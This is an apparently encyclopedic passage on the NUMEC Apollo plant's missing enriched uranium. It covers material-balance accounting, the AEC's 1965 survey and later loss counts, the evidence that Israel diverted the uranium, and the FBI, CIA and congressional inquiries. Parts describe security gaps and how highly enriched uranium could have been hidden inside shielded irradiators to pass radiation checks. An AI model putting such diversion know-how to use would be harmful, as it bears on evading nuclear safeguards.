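Until 1964 American law did not allow private firms to own enriched uranium. NUMEC held the government's uranium on lease or under contract and generally had to pay for what it lost. The *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967) by Congress's General Accounting Office reports that NUMEC had 1,625 kilograms of U-235 in stock at the end of 1966, worth about $19.5 million, or about $12,000 a kilogram.

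### How a material balance works

A plant that handles uranium checks for losses with a material balance, which works much like a bank statement:

gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − known losses − closing stock

Accountants now call the gap the inventory difference, though older documents call it material unaccounted for, or MUF. Some writers on Apollo subtract the known losses and others do not, which causes much of the confusion about how much uranium is missing.

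A plant where nothing is stolen will also have a gap in its accounts. Uranium collects in air filters, on the walls of glove boxes and inside pipes, and some leaves in waste water or on workers' shoes. Scrap is the hardest to measure, because a sample from the top of a drum of ash or sludge may have a much higher concentration of uranium than the rest. Random measurement errors should partly cancel out over the years, since they make the stock look too large about as often as too small. If the gap keeps growing, the plant is losing uranium, measuring it with a consistent bias, or having it stolen.

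### The survey of November 1965

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the uranium and licensed the plant. In November 1965 it sent a team to take inventory at Apollo, and the AEC's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966) gives the results. NUMEC had started with no U-235 and had since received 14,693 kilograms and shipped 13,993. It had 522 kilograms left on 31 October, so 178 kilograms were missing before any allowance for known losses. NUMEC had reported only 149.

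The team then estimated how much of the missing uranium it could account for. The largest item was 58 kilograms in liquid waste, or about 20 grams a day over eight years. Another 14 kilograms had gone up the exhaust stacks, 5 had left on clothing and shoes, and 3 had burned in a vault fire in 1963. There were 2.2 kilograms in the soil of a burial pit and 2 in drums of waste. These add up to 84.2 kilograms, leaving 93.8 that the team could not explain.

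Some of these estimates were rough. NUMEC had never measured its laundry losses, so the team used a rate from a government plant in Tennessee. The liquid waste was cloudy, but NUMEC sampled it above the bottom of the tank and would have missed any uranium that had settled. The team thought the waste could have held another 15 kilograms because of this. If so, the unexplained loss was closer to 79 kilograms than 94.

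Uranium also turned up in places where NUMEC had not counted it. The plant had 731 used air filters in storage, and 704 of them were not on its inventory. The team estimated that all the filters together held about 6.5 kilograms. NUMEC had also buried waste that it believed contained almost no uranium, but when workers dug up the 1963 pit, the team expected to recover 5.5 kilograms from it. Including this uranium in the closing stock of 522 kilograms made the gap smaller.

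The Atomic Energy Commission tested one innocent explanation for the missing uranium, which was measurement error. If NUMEC had consistently understated the uranium in its products, it would have shipped more than it recorded, and the difference would have looked like a loss. The commission compared NUMEC's measurements with those of its customer Westinghouse on one large contract. The two laboratories' totals for the whole contract differed by 15 grams of uranium, too little to explain the loss.

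### The Westinghouse contract

That contract produced about a third of the total loss. Westinghouse's Astronuclear Laboratory, which worked on nuclear rockets, had supplied NUMEC with uranium enriched to about 93 percent, containing 1,013 kilograms of U-235, to turn into uranium carbide. When NUMEC was preparing to close the contract in 1965, about 61 kilograms, or 6 percent, were missing.

NUMEC replied that the work was unusually dusty and might really have lost up to 30 kilograms. It attributed much of the rest to its bookkeeping. The company ran scrap from different contracts through the same equipment without fully cleaning it between contracts, and divided the recovered uranium among the customers by formula. It had assumed that scrap recovery lost 1.5 percent, but two later jobs that it kept separate lost 6.1 and about 3 percent. So NUMEC had probably returned too much uranium to its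 earlier customers, some of it from Westinghouse's scrap. Westinghouse's contract was the last large one still open, so it had to absorb everyone's losses.

The Atomic Energy Commission's team thought it highly probable that such transfers had happened. Moving uranium from one customer's account to another's reduces the 61-kilogram Westinghouse loss but not the plant's total loss of 178 kilograms. It does change the timing, because if NUMEC is right, part of the Westinghouse loss happened on other jobs, some of them years earlier.

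The team asked for production records that might have settled the matter, but learned that supervisors had thrown out many of them during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission describes the destruction as inadvertent. This is plausible because the plant kept such poor records, but a guilty manager would have given the same explanation.

### Why the totals differ

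Later counts are much higher than the 1966 survey's. Mattson summarizes a May 1982 letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, and a later count by the Department of Energy.

| Period | U-235 missing (kg) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up to October 1965 | 178 | All losses |
| Start-up to October 1965 | 93.8 | All losses minus 84.2 kg of estimated known losses |
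| Start-up to December 1966 | 260 | All losses that NUMEC reported |
| Start-up to 1968 | 269 | Energy Department count |
| Start-up to 1978 | 345 | Energy Department count: the 269 kg plus 76 kg after 1968 |
| 1957 to 1978 | 463 | NRC count before the plant was dismantled |
| 1957 to 1978 | 368 | NRC count minus 95 kg recovered during dismantling |
| 1957 to 1978 | 337 | NRC count also minus 31 kg held in walls and floors |

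The two final figures, 337 and 345, are close. The Energy Department presumably allowed for most of the uranium workers recovered from the building, since its total is far below 463.

Neither figure is comparable with the 93.8 kilograms of 1965. The totals rise from 178 to 260 to 269, which suggests that the later counts, like the 178, still include known losses such as uranium that went down the drain. Subtracting the 84 kilograms of known losses from 337 would leave about 250, and subtracting known losses after 1965 would lower that further. The unexplained amount is therefore probably well below the 300-odd kilograms that writers usually quote, though nobody seems to have calculated it for the plant's whole life.

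*Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) puts the unexplained loss at more than 330 kilograms by 1968. This looks like a mistake. The Energy Department's count for 1968 is 269 kilograms, a figure Mattson uses elsewhere, and the total passes 330 only when the losses of the following decade are included. By then NUMEC belonged to large corporations that nobody suspected of helping Israel.

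A remark by Gilinsky in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* has the same problem. He says the unexplained losses in the few years after 1965 were even larger than those in the famous inventory. According to the Energy Department's figures, the plant lost another 91 kilograms by the end of 1968, which is about the same as the earlier 93.8, and some of this later loss must have had ordinary causes.

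Still, average losses fell from roughly 24 kilograms a year up to 1968 to fewer than 8 a year afterwards. A thief's departure, better accounting, or less work with highly enriched uranium would each produce that pattern.

### How large the loss was

The missing 178 kilograms were 1.2 percent of everything the plant had received, and the unexplained 93.8 kilograms were 0.64 percent. The survey covered all the enriched uranium at Apollo, including low-enriched power-station fuel, but later writers usually treat the whole loss as HEU. If they are right, the loss was a larger share of the plant's HEU than these percentages suggest.

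By the end of 1966, according to the General Accounting Office, receipts had risen to about 21,750 kilograms and losses to 260, still 1.2 percent. After the survey, the plant had received about 7,000 kilograms and its losses had risen by 82, almost exactly the old rate. AEC inspectors had watched its scrap recovery for part of that winter. Such a steady rate is easier to explain by leaks and dust than by theft, although some of the 82 kilograms may have been older losses discovered only when NUMEC processed its backlog of scrap.

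The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that Apollo's losses were larger than those of comparable commercial plants, both in kilograms and as a share of throughput, but did not think they were surprisingly large given how varied and experimental the work was. Gilinsky and Mattson treat the same comparison as grounds for suspicion. Both readings are reasonable, because either theft or careless handling of difficult work would make a plant lose more than its competitors.

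The loss was a small share of the plant's throughput, but it was enough for several bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU as enough for one bomb. The 93.8 kilograms were therefore nearly four bombs' worth, and the final 337 would be more than thirteen. A plant that takes in 7,000 kilograms in 14 months, as Apollo did, would have to account for its uranium to within about 0.35 percent to notice that one bomb's worth was missing. NUMEC's normal losses were more than three times that percentage.

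### Accounting that presumed honesty

The AEC decided in 1955 not to impose detailed accounting or security rules on its licensees. It reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would look after valuable material they had to pay for, and that criminal penalties would deter theft. The General Accounting Office traced the problems at Apollo directly to this policy.

The policy protected the government's money reasonably well. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium, and Shapiro told the commissioners in 1965 that it had paid up to $1 million for losses in earlier years. But having to pay would not deter someone who wanted the uranium more than the money. At $12,000 a kilogram, enough U-235 for a bomb cost $300,000. Any government that wanted a nuclear weapon would gladly have paid that, and a company acting for it could have taken the uranium, reported a processing loss and paid the bill.

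NUMEC's books could not have exposed such a scheme. The company recorded most losses only when it closed a contract, using the estimate it had made when bidding, before the work began. The AEC's survey also depended heavily on NUMEC, which had supplied the figures for 99 percent of the 522 kilograms in the closing stock. The survey team reweighed 146 of about 2,300 items and found six unexplained discrepancies, which was within its statistical limit. The AEC did not independently measure NUMEC's domestic or foreign shipments. It relied on the company's controls and on the customer's agreement that the right amount had arrived, which would be worthless if the customer and NUMEC were colluding.

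In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility", according to briefing minutes that Mattson reproduces. They said the system might not reveal a deliberate and systematic diversion if the shipper was colluding with a foreign government.

They had also had years of warning about NUMEC. In 1962 an AEC team found incomplete ledgers and learned that the plant had gone from March 1961 to May 1962 without a physical inventory. The following April the AEC's Oak Ridge office called the company's progress "very commendable". A year after that the same office found more uranium under some scrap contracts than NUMEC was supposed to have, and threatened to cut off the company's supply. The General Accounting Office complained that the AEC had mostly relied on encouragement and suggestions. The AEC did not approve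 rules requiring certain licensees to have written accounting procedures and take inventory at least once a year until January 1967.

### Guards, locks and vaults

The Atomic Energy Commission's survey team found no evidence of theft and thought several features of the plant made it less likely. NUMEC kept its enriched uranium locked up, except for material being processed. Visitors came in through a supervised waiting room, and no container had ever been reported missing.

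*A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) gives a much less reassuring picture. The three worked for the NRC and used old files to reconstruct the plant's security in the spring of 1964. On evenings, nights and weekends, one guard covered both the uranium plant and the office building. Nobody searched people as they left, apart from an occasional look inside lunch buckets, and the exits had no metal or radiation detectors. The plant's only security alarm was a gong on the truck gate, which the guard might have been too far away to hear.

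Storage was not much better. Guards found uranium vaults unlocked and unattended three times between April 1963 and June 1964. One vault for highly enriched products had a screened ventilation hole, 16 by 30 inches, in its outside wall. During a government audit, one person forced the screen partly open in 15 seconds without tools. NUMEC put no tamper-proof seals on its containers and checked waste bound for burial only for health hazards.

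Altman and colleagues admit that their statements about missing precautions are somewhat conjectural, because they often had to infer them from gaps in the files. Most of what they describe was also legal. In October 1964 the AEC stopped applying its security requirements to unclassified material if the licensee was financially responsible for losses, and a special inspection in 1966 found that NUMEC still met the old standard.

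Charles Keller, who led the Oak Ridge office's oversight of the plant's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that sloppy operations had probably caused most of the loss. He thought removing 50 kilograms would have taken a great deal of collusion, but added that if he were planning to steal nuclear material, he would choose exactly this kind of plant. Unlike Keller, the NRC's staff concluded that removing uranium would have been relatively easy.

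### The burial ground

Some of the missing uranium may still be in the ground. NUMEC buried waste on a hillside in Parks Township, about six miles from Apollo. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers had up to 100,000 tons of waste to dig up, identify and ship away, and that this would take at least another decade. Robert Alvarez, a former Energy Department adviser who doubts the theft theory, told Thomas that nobody can fully account for the plant's material until the excavation is finished.

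The two pits that workers opened in 1965 held about 8 kilograms of U-235 in total, including what had leaked into the soil. The rest of the site would have to contain more than ten times as much to explain the 93.8 kilograms. If excavation found that much, the case for theft would be far weaker. Finding little would not prove theft, because a great deal of uranium left Apollo as liquid and smoke, which excavation cannot recover.

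## Did the Apollo uranium go to Israel? The evidence and the investigations

No prosecutor ever charged anyone over the uranium missing from Apollo, and nobody has proved that Israel got any of it. Two former officials believe that it did. Victor Gilinsky was a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when the CIA briefed the NRC's senior staff about Apollo in 1976, and Roger Mattson led an NRC task force on the matter. Their article *Revisiting the NUMEC Affair* (2010), which the research institute IRmep (2011) attached to a request for government records, concludes that Israel probably stole the uranium. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky (2013) wrote that the theft was beyond a reasonable doubt. Mattson has also described the evidence as strong but not incontrovertible. These three judgments rest largely on the same facts.

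### Shapiro's Israeli contacts

NUMEC did business with Israel openly. It bought and sold goods for the Israeli defence ministry, and it had a joint venture, ISORAD, with Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. ISORAD was meant to develop irradiators, machines that expose fruit to radiation to kill insects. An Israeli scientist also worked at NUMEC for nine months, according to Courthouse News Service.

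Zalman Shapiro, the company's president, was less open about whom he met. In November 1968 about ten American scientists came to his house to meet Avraham Hermoni, the scientific counsellor at the Israeli embassy, who also ran LAKAM's work in Washington. Shapiro told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that they had discussed how to help Israel with its technical problems. In June 1969 he had a hurried meeting at Pittsburgh airport with Jeruham Kafkafi, one of Hermoni's subordinates. When AEC interviewers asked about the meeting in August, he said it was about an overdue invoice. Twelve days later he added by telephone that Kafkafi had asked about a man at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose name Shapiro said he could not remember.

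His later statements are also inconsistent. He told the FBI in June 1977 that he had never knowingly been in contact with foreign intelligence officers. Eighteen months later he admitted to Congressman Morris Udall that he had met the head of Israeli military intelligence.

Shapiro was evidently hiding something, but it may not have been uranium theft. LAKAM wanted information as well as materials, and a well-connected American chemist with a high security clearance could have been useful to it without stealing any uranium. An FBI wiretap recorded him saying that he was worth more to Israel if he stayed in the United States. The FBI watched Shapiro in 1968 and 1969, about three years after the AEC discovered the shortage. It learned whom he knew, but it was too late to catch him shipping uranium in 1963 or 1965.

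### The visit of September 1968

On 10 September 1968 four Israelis visited Apollo. The AEC had to approve foreign visitors, so NUMEC identified them to the agency as Hermoni, from the embassy; Rafael Eitan, a chemist at the defence ministry; and Avraham Bendor and Ephraim Biegun, both of a "Department of Electronics".

Hermoni's title was real, although he had also been technical director of Israel's bomb project. Eitan was not a chemist but a senior Mossad officer who had led the team that kidnapped the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. He was later involved in Operation Plumbat and the Pollard case. Bendor had been his deputy in the Eichmann operation and later headed Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Biegun ran a secret-service technical department.

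NUMEC's security manager told the AEC that the four had met Shapiro and four of his staff to discuss small generators fuelled with plutonium-238. This isotope is no use for bombs, but its steady heat can generate electricity for years. Gilinsky and Mattson's 2010 article calls the visitors an astonishingly inappropriate group for such a discussion. That description fits Eitan, but a spy agency has obvious uses for a power source that runs unattended, and Biegun, a specialist in electronics and communications, was a sensible person to send.

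The talks also continued. Shapiro spoke to Hermoni and Biegun in Washington on 30 September, when both were anxious to move ahead, and he wrote to Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, to ask about the licensing rules for such generators. He would hardly have needed to write to Seaborg if the generators had been only a cover story. Perhaps the Israelis had two purposes, and Eitan came along to look the place over.

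Eitan's visit cannot explain a shortage that the AEC had found three years earlier. Gilinsky and Mattson connect the visit with the losses of 1966 to 1968. But by the end of 1966 NUMEC had already reported losing all but nine of the 269 kilograms in the Energy Department's count for 1968. The two counts may not cover exactly the same material, but they make a large theft around the time of the visit unlikely. Grant Smith's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2015), a lawsuit against the CIA for its files on the case, calls 1968 the year of NUMEC's highest losses, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

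A visit by Eitan before 1965 would matter far more. One popular history of the Mossad puts him at Apollo in the early 1960s, but Gilinsky and Mattson, who cite it, say only that he might have been there.

### How uranium could have left the plant

In November 1968 a NUMEC employee gave the FBI a four-page description of how the company packed its food irradiators. He said it would have been simple to put large quantities of highly enriched uranium inside them and ship them to Israel "with no questions asked."

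He was probably right. An irradiator holds intensely radioactive cobalt-60 behind thick lead. A little lead stops most of HEU's weak radiation, and the cobalt's radiation would mask the rest. A customs officer with a radiation meter would have noticed nothing unusual and would not have wanted to open the machine. As metal, the 94 kilograms that the AEC could not explain in 1965 would fill only about five litres, although a smuggler would have to split it into small, well-separated packages to prevent a chain reaction. But the employee did not claim to have seen anyone smuggle uranium this way.

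Other suspicious shipments have the same weakness. In December 1963 NUMEC delivered a 600-pound package, listed as neutron sources, to the Israeli airline El Al. Gilinsky and Mattson note that the plant lost more HEU in 1963 than in any other year covered by the AEC's inventory. But neutron sources travel in heavy shielding, so the package's weight is weak evidence that it held uranium. Another former employee, Marlin Ebert, described a night shipment in 1969 or 1970 in lead casks with room to spare, but he was not there when workers packed them.

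NUMEC also exported 936 pounds (about 425 kilograms) of uranium under 28 contracts, and the AEC could not independently verify where it went. To send out an extra 94 kilograms by overfilling these orders, the company would have had to ship about a fifth more than it declared.

### The witness on the loading dock

Only one person is known to have described what may have been a diversion in progress. The FBI interviewed him at his home on 21 March 1980 and blacked out his name before releasing the report, which Smith reproduces in full.

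The man had started work at NUMEC in February 1965, running a machine in the low-enriched area. One night in late March or early April, he told the agents, his machine was shut down and he went out to the loading dock for some air, where he saw a flatbed truck carrying four or five steel cabinets. Shapiro, who was normally calm and rarely came to the factory floor, was pacing. The shipping foreman and a company driver were opening storage tubes known as stove pipes, each holding three or four polished aluminium canisters of the kind used for highly enriched uranium. The foreman checked the label on every canister against a shipping order before the two men packed the tubes into a cabinet. When the foreman put the order down, the witness read it and saw that it listed the destination as Israel, by ship. Someone snatched it away, and an armed guard ordered him off the dock. The next day the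 personnel manager threatened to fire him if he talked.

The quantities are at least plausible. The witness saw the men put three canisters into one cabinet. If they filled every cabinet that way, the truck carried between 36 and 60 canisters, each about three inches wide and six inches tall. To hold the missing 94 kilograms, each would have needed roughly 1.6 to 2.6 kilograms of U-235, an amount that would fit in a canister that size.

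But he told this story fifteen years later, after newspaper reports about Shapiro had set him thinking. Babcock & Wilcox, the plant's new owner, had fired him in October 1978 for abandoning his job after an illness that he blamed on the work. The firing is a reason for caution, although a grudge against the company would not obviously lead him to accuse Shapiro, who had left years before. The witness had been at the plant for only a few weeks when he saw the truck, and he was judging what was unusual in a department where he did not normally work.

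The foreman ticked off the canisters on a shipping order marked for Israel, which a thief would have no obvious reason to do. He may have been keeping a private tally, or this may have been a legal shipment that looked sinister at night. Mattson's summary makes the scene more dramatic by putting armed strangers on the dock, but in the FBI's report the men loading the truck were NUMEC employees whom the witness could name.

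The FBI could therefore have questioned the foreman and the driver. Gilinsky and Mattson found no sign that it did.

A CIA memorandum of March 1972, probably by John Hadden, the agency's former station chief in Tel Aviv, gave a different period: three weeks in January 1964, when the workers were on strike and supervisors ran the plant. It stated that a fire had destroyed the shipping records during the strike. The AEC's survey team had heard that supervisors threw records out in a clean-up, so the CIA may have confused that loss with a fire in a uranium vault the year before. The suspected dates run from 1963 to 1965, and no piece of evidence supports the date suggested by another.

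### The samples from Dimona

The best evidence for a diversion, if the reports of it are accurate, comes from the ground near Israel's reactor. Workshops that handle uranium release microscopic particles, some of which settle on soil and plants outside the fence. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in these particles with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Uranium much richer in U-235 than natural uranium must have come from an enrichment plant.

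Hadden, who was in Tel Aviv from 1963 to 1967, had the job of collecting samples around Dimona. Several people who later heard about the results said the CIA had found traces of highly enriched uranium by 1968. The agency doubted that Israel had enriched the uranium itself and began looking for a foreign source.

Mattson's argument that the source was Apollo depends on his view that the traces were 97.7 percent U-235. Only the AEC's enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium that highly enriched, and all of it went into fuel for the US Navy's reactors, some of which NUMEC processed. The United States had legally sent Israel HEU for a research reactor at Nahal Soreq, about 100 kilometres from Dimona, but that fuel was 93 percent U-235. If the traces were 97.7 percent, they could not have come from the legal fuel, and somebody must have brought American naval uranium to Israel.

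The facts about Portsmouth are solid and come from an Energy Department history that the government declassified in 2006. The 97.7 percent enrichment figure for the samples is not firmly established, because no CIA record released so far contains it. Mattson writes in one place that the uranium came from Portsmouth *if* it was 97.7 percent enriched, but elsewhere in the same text he treats the figure as a CIA finding.

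The reports described a Portsmouth "signature". In January 1979 the Washington Star cited government sources who said that Alfred Starbird, a retired general, had told investigators about a conversation with a CIA official. According to Starbird, the official said that a sample from Israel matched uranium from Portsmouth. The official was evidently Theodore Shackley, who briefed Starbird and two colleagues in July 1977. Shackley told congressional staff a few days later that he was not a scientist and had not taken part in the original events. The public evidence is therefore a newspaper's report of unnamed sources relaying Starbird's account of what Shackley told him about a laboratory result.

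Seaborg left a second account, in which two Energy Department inspectors told him in June 1978 that someone had picked up uranium in Israel that was identifiable as Portsmouth's. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the department was then investigating Shackley's briefing and had interviewed Edward Giller, another general who attended it, only weeks earlier. Seaborg's note adds that the United States had officially sold such uranium to Israel and that this could explain the sample, though it is unclear whether he or the inspectors made the point. Giller raised the same possibility and also warned that the CIA's human sources might have been wrong.

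The objection about legal fuel fails if the laboratory really measured 97.7 percent enrichment, but it is fairly strong if the laboratory suspected Portsmouth only for some other reason, such as the pattern of minor isotopes, because the 93 percent fuel might have had the same pattern.

Telling the two grades apart would have been difficult. Soil already contains natural uranium, so a laboratory that dissolves the whole sample measures only an average enrichment. A trace of 97.7 percent uranium raises that average as much as a 5 percent larger trace of 93 percent uranium. To recover the original enrichment, the laboratory has to isolate individual particles or get useful measurements of the other isotopes. The CIA may well have done this, but the released papers don't describe how.

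An outline the CIA prepared for a February 1978 briefing of the NRC gives another reason for doubt. Under the results of the agency's "deductive analysis", it lists NUMEC, Shapiro and "Centrifuge". Centrifuges enrich uranium, and Israel had been researching them for years. If the CIA had already matched the particles to a product made only in Ohio, it would not have needed much deduction to rule out an Israeli centrifuge. The outline may simply retrace the history of the inquiry, but it suggests that the conclusion rested partly on eliminating alternatives.

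Even if the figure is right, the enrichment level alone cannot show which firm a particle came from, because Babcock & Wilcox and United Nuclear also made naval fuel. Gilinsky and Mattson single out NUMEC because it lost a larger share of its HEU than other firms and because its managers had close ties to Israel. These are good reasons to suspect it first, but they are the same circumstantial evidence as before, so the samples are less independent confirmation of the case against NUMEC than they first seem.

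Naval uranium could also have reached Israel by accident. Some uranium left Apollo on clothing and shoes, NUMEC shipped equipment to Israel, Shapiro visited often, and an Israeli scientist had worked at the plant for months. Accidental contamination could explain one speck of 97.7 percent uranium near Dimona, but would be a very unlikely explanation for many specks in a pattern pointing back to a building inside the fence. The public does not know whether the CIA found one speck or such a pattern.

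If the CIA did find a good number of uranium particles enriched to 97.7 percent, a diversion from Apollo is the most likely explanation, but it is still very uncertain whether the CIA found them.

### The case for an innocent loss

Shapiro always denied a diversion. He told the FBI in 1977 that there had never been one to his knowledge and that it was very unlikely anyone could have managed it. When Udall questioned him in December 1978, he brought three lawyers and a long written brief, and he did not testify under oath. His denials are weak evidence, since a guilty man would have denied it too, but neither the wiretaps nor the later interviews produced an admission.

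Charles Keller blamed sloppy operations. His opinion carries more weight because his office in Oak Ridge had discovered the shortage and he had no reason to protect NUMEC. He told the FBI that a thief who sent the uranium to another company with forged papers would have needed collusion inside the plant and an accomplice at the other company. But he also said there was "absolutely no way to say how or where it went."

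FBI agents made a related argument to the CIA in 1976. They said that for NUMEC's total losses to include a sizeable theft, its manufacturing losses would have to have been unusually low, which they thought impossible in such a primitive plant. This argument weighs against the largest estimates of the theft, but is weaker against smaller ones. Even if thieves had taken all of the unexplained 94 kilograms by 1965, the plant would still have lost another 84 kilograms down drains, up chimneys and in the rubbish, which is not an unusually low amount.

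Seaborg defended Shapiro for the rest of his life. In his last book he repeated the journalist Seymour Hersh's claim that workers had found the missing uranium when they dismantled the plant. Workers did recover 95 kilograms of U-235. Gilinsky replies that this has no bearing on whether uranium was diverted, because more than 300 kilograms remained missing and the AEC may already have counted some of the recovered material as normal losses.

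Both overstate their case. The recovery did not account for the whole loss, so it does not clear Shapiro. But it showed that the building had absorbed a lot of uranium that earlier inventories had missed, as one would expect if the loss was innocent. Seaborg was also defending his own record, since he had run the AEC throughout the period when the uranium disappeared.

The evidence that most weakens the case for theft comes from the CIA. Shackley told Senator John Glenn in August 1977 that he had seen no single document that conclusively showed a diversion had occurred. He told Udall that the agency had never obtained hard intelligence clearly linking NUMEC to Israeli uranium bombs. In February 1978 CIA officials told the NRC that there was no hard evidence, but that a series of events and facts made a diversion "a likely possibility."

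These statements are not a retraction. Shackley told Glenn that the CIA wanted to improve an intelligence estimate, while the FBI needed material for a criminal case, and evidence good enough for an estimate can be useless for a prosecution. He may also have been protecting how the CIA got its samples. Yet a clear laboratory match to American naval uranium would have been quite close to hard evidence, so either Shackley was choosing his words very carefully or the match was less clear than Starbird remembered.

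### From the AEC to Hoover, 1965 to 1969

The AEC had good reasons not to want to find a theft. It had relied on companies to look after their own uranium, it was promoting nuclear power, and it answered to a powerful congressional committee. In February 1966 its staff proposed to tell the committee that the AEC had no evidence or suspicion of a diversion, although it could not say unequivocally that none had happened. The same day, Seaborg wrote to the committee's chairman that an FBI inquiry was not warranted "in the absence of evidence or suspicion" of a crime, although as far as the released records show, nobody had yet looked for evidence.

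An AEC team then asked about 36 NUMEC employees whether they knew of any diversion. None did, though some guards said diversion would have been possible. Marcus Rowden, an AEC lawyer, had told the team to take no written statements and to return to Washington at the first sign of illegal activity. The instruction may have been proper, because the FBI was responsible for investigating crimes under the Atomic Energy Act. But the AEC was also assuring the FBI that there was no crime to investigate. The FBI investigated only whether Shapiro should register as a foreign agent, and did not ask him about the missing uranium when it interviewed him in June 1966.

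The CIA got the matter reopened. It could not legally investigate inside the United States, so on 2 April 1968 its director, Richard Helms, wrote to Attorney General Ramsey Clark to ask for a discreet inquiry into Shapiro's relationship with the Israeli government. Helms also told President Johnson. Carl Duckett, then a senior CIA official, recalled that Johnson ordered Helms to tell nobody else, not even Secretary of State Dean Rusk. But a memorandum Duckett wrote in 1976 lists Rusk among the people Helms informed.

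FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved the new investigation but noted that he doubted it was wise. His agents tapped Shapiro's telephone without a warrant, which would have made the recordings hard to use in court. They interviewed relatively few people. In January 1969 the Pittsburgh office reported that it had not resolved whether Shapiro had diverted uranium, and advised against interviewing him because it might alert his associates.

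Hoover closed the case that September. He told Helms that further investigation was unlikely to produce stronger facts and that the only effective remedy was to take away Shapiro's clearance and his secret contracts. The AEC refused, although it admitted to Congress that Shapiro had been "less than completely candid". Seaborg worried about how scientists would react if the AEC punished Shapiro without a hearing. In 1971 the commissioners found him a job at Westinghouse that needed no clearance, which ended the dispute.

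By then the FBI had spent more than a year investigating how close Shapiro was to Israel, and much less time on what had happened to the uranium. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote to President Nixon that circumstantial evidence suggested that Israel had illegally obtained fissile material from the United States by about 1965. Nixon does not seem to have reacted.

### The second round, 1976 to the early 1980s

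The case resurfaced after James Conran, an engineer at the NRC, repeatedly complained that he could not see an intelligence report on Israel that he needed for his work on safeguards. In February 1976 the NRC's chairman invited Duckett to dispel the rumours, but Duckett told about a dozen officials that the CIA believed Israel had taken HEU from Apollo and used it in its first bombs.

The news quickly reached President Ford. On 22 April his attorney general, Edward Levi, told him that the FBI had never investigated the loss itself, because the AEC had said that bad accounting was the likely cause. The Justice Department therefore could not say that there was no evidence of a crime. Levi listed ten possible offences, some of which concerned unlawful removal of uranium. Others, such as being an accessory after the fact, appeared to refer to federal officials who might have covered up the removal.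 He ordered the FBI to investigate, more than ten years after the AEC's inventory.

By August 1976, the agents felt they had "none of the tools necessary" for the job, according to papers described by Courthouse News Service. The CIA had also kept some details of its NUMEC information from the FBI, as acknowledged in a paper Shackley used to brief two agents in May 1977. Anthony Lapham, the CIA's general counsel, had questioned withholding the information a month earlier. He pointed out that other agencies were concluding that there was no evidence of diversion, which was difficult to reconcile with what the CIA knew.

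In the summer of 1977 the Carter administration was about to publish figures on uranium missing from plants across the country, and reporters were bound to ask about Apollo. John Marcum of the National Security Council staff heard the CIA's case from Shackley by telephone on 28 July and judged it "persuasive, though not conclusive." Five days later Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter that a diversion might have occurred, but that no evidence proved it and one had to decide by instinct. He also advised keeping attention on technical arguments about uranium accounting and away from the CIA's information, particularly because the secretary of state was about to visit the Middle East.

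Brzezinski was right that the evidence was inconclusive, but the FBI had not yet finished its investigation. His advice was mostly about publicity. In 2014, he told the Wall Street Journal that something did seem to have happened, and wondered what the United States could have said to Israel: "give it back?"

Officials kept telling Congress that there was no evidence, a position first taken in 1966 by an agency that had not looked for any. Lee Gossick, executive director of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, repeated it in August 1977, and the commission then had to examine whether he had misled anyone. In an interview for the commission's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive* (1978), a staff member named Smith said that he and his colleagues had written "no evidence" of theft in a report on missing uranium because none of them had any. Smith had not been at the CIA's briefing, and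 the staff were honestly reporting what they knew.

The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, also could not determine whether a diversion had taken place, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of its secret December 1978 report. The CIA and the FBI had repeatedly refused to hand over documents, so the auditors could not check much of what people told them. FBI agents told them that the circumstantial information could lead a person to conclude that a diversion had occurred, but that there was no substantive proof. In *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979), the office argued that the two agencies had no legal right to refuse most of its requests, but conceded that it had no power to compel them.

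The FBI kept interviewing former employees into 1980, including the man from the loading dock, and the case wound down soon afterwards. James Connor, who had handled it in Ford's White House, thought that something probably had happened but that by 1976 the trail was too cold to act on. Udall, a former prosecutor, told the BBC in 1979 that if his life depended on the right answer, he would probably say there had been a diversion.

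### Releases since 2016

In December 2017 the CIA released a fuller text of its August 1974 intelligence estimate, *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. According to the estimate, it was "likely that the Israelis acquired a quantity of weapons grade uranium some years ago", and with such a stock they would only have had to build the bombs.

Smith (2018), in *In 1974 CIA Claimed Israeli Nuclear Missiles Could Hit Neighbors*, takes this as a clear reference to NUMEC. He is probably right, but the passage names no company and gives no reason for the judgement. The AEC's representative dissented in a footnote, stating that he had no information to support the judgement. Smith links the dissent to the AEC's long habit of denying a theft. The dissent would also make sense if the CIA had never shown the representative its results from Dimona.

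The estimate shows that by 1974 the belief was more than a private theory of Duckett's or Hadden's, since the other agencies on the intelligence board let the sentence stand. But it adds nothing about how the uranium got to Israel. More recent releases mostly concern other questions. The papers Burr and Cohen published in 2024 deal with Dimona's plutonium plant, and the documents behind their 2025 article concern how Israel hid the plant from American inspectors.

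The NRC last commented on the matter in 2009, when Shapiro, then 89, tried to clear his name through Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. The commission replied that it had no specific evidence of a diversion but could not unequivocally rule one out. The AEC's staff had proposed telling Congress almost the same thing in 1966. Shapiro died in 2016. The laboratory's results from Dimona have not been made public, and when Mattson published his collection of documents, the CIA had not disclosed which laboratory did the work.

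## Operation Plumbat: 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate shipped to Israel in 1968

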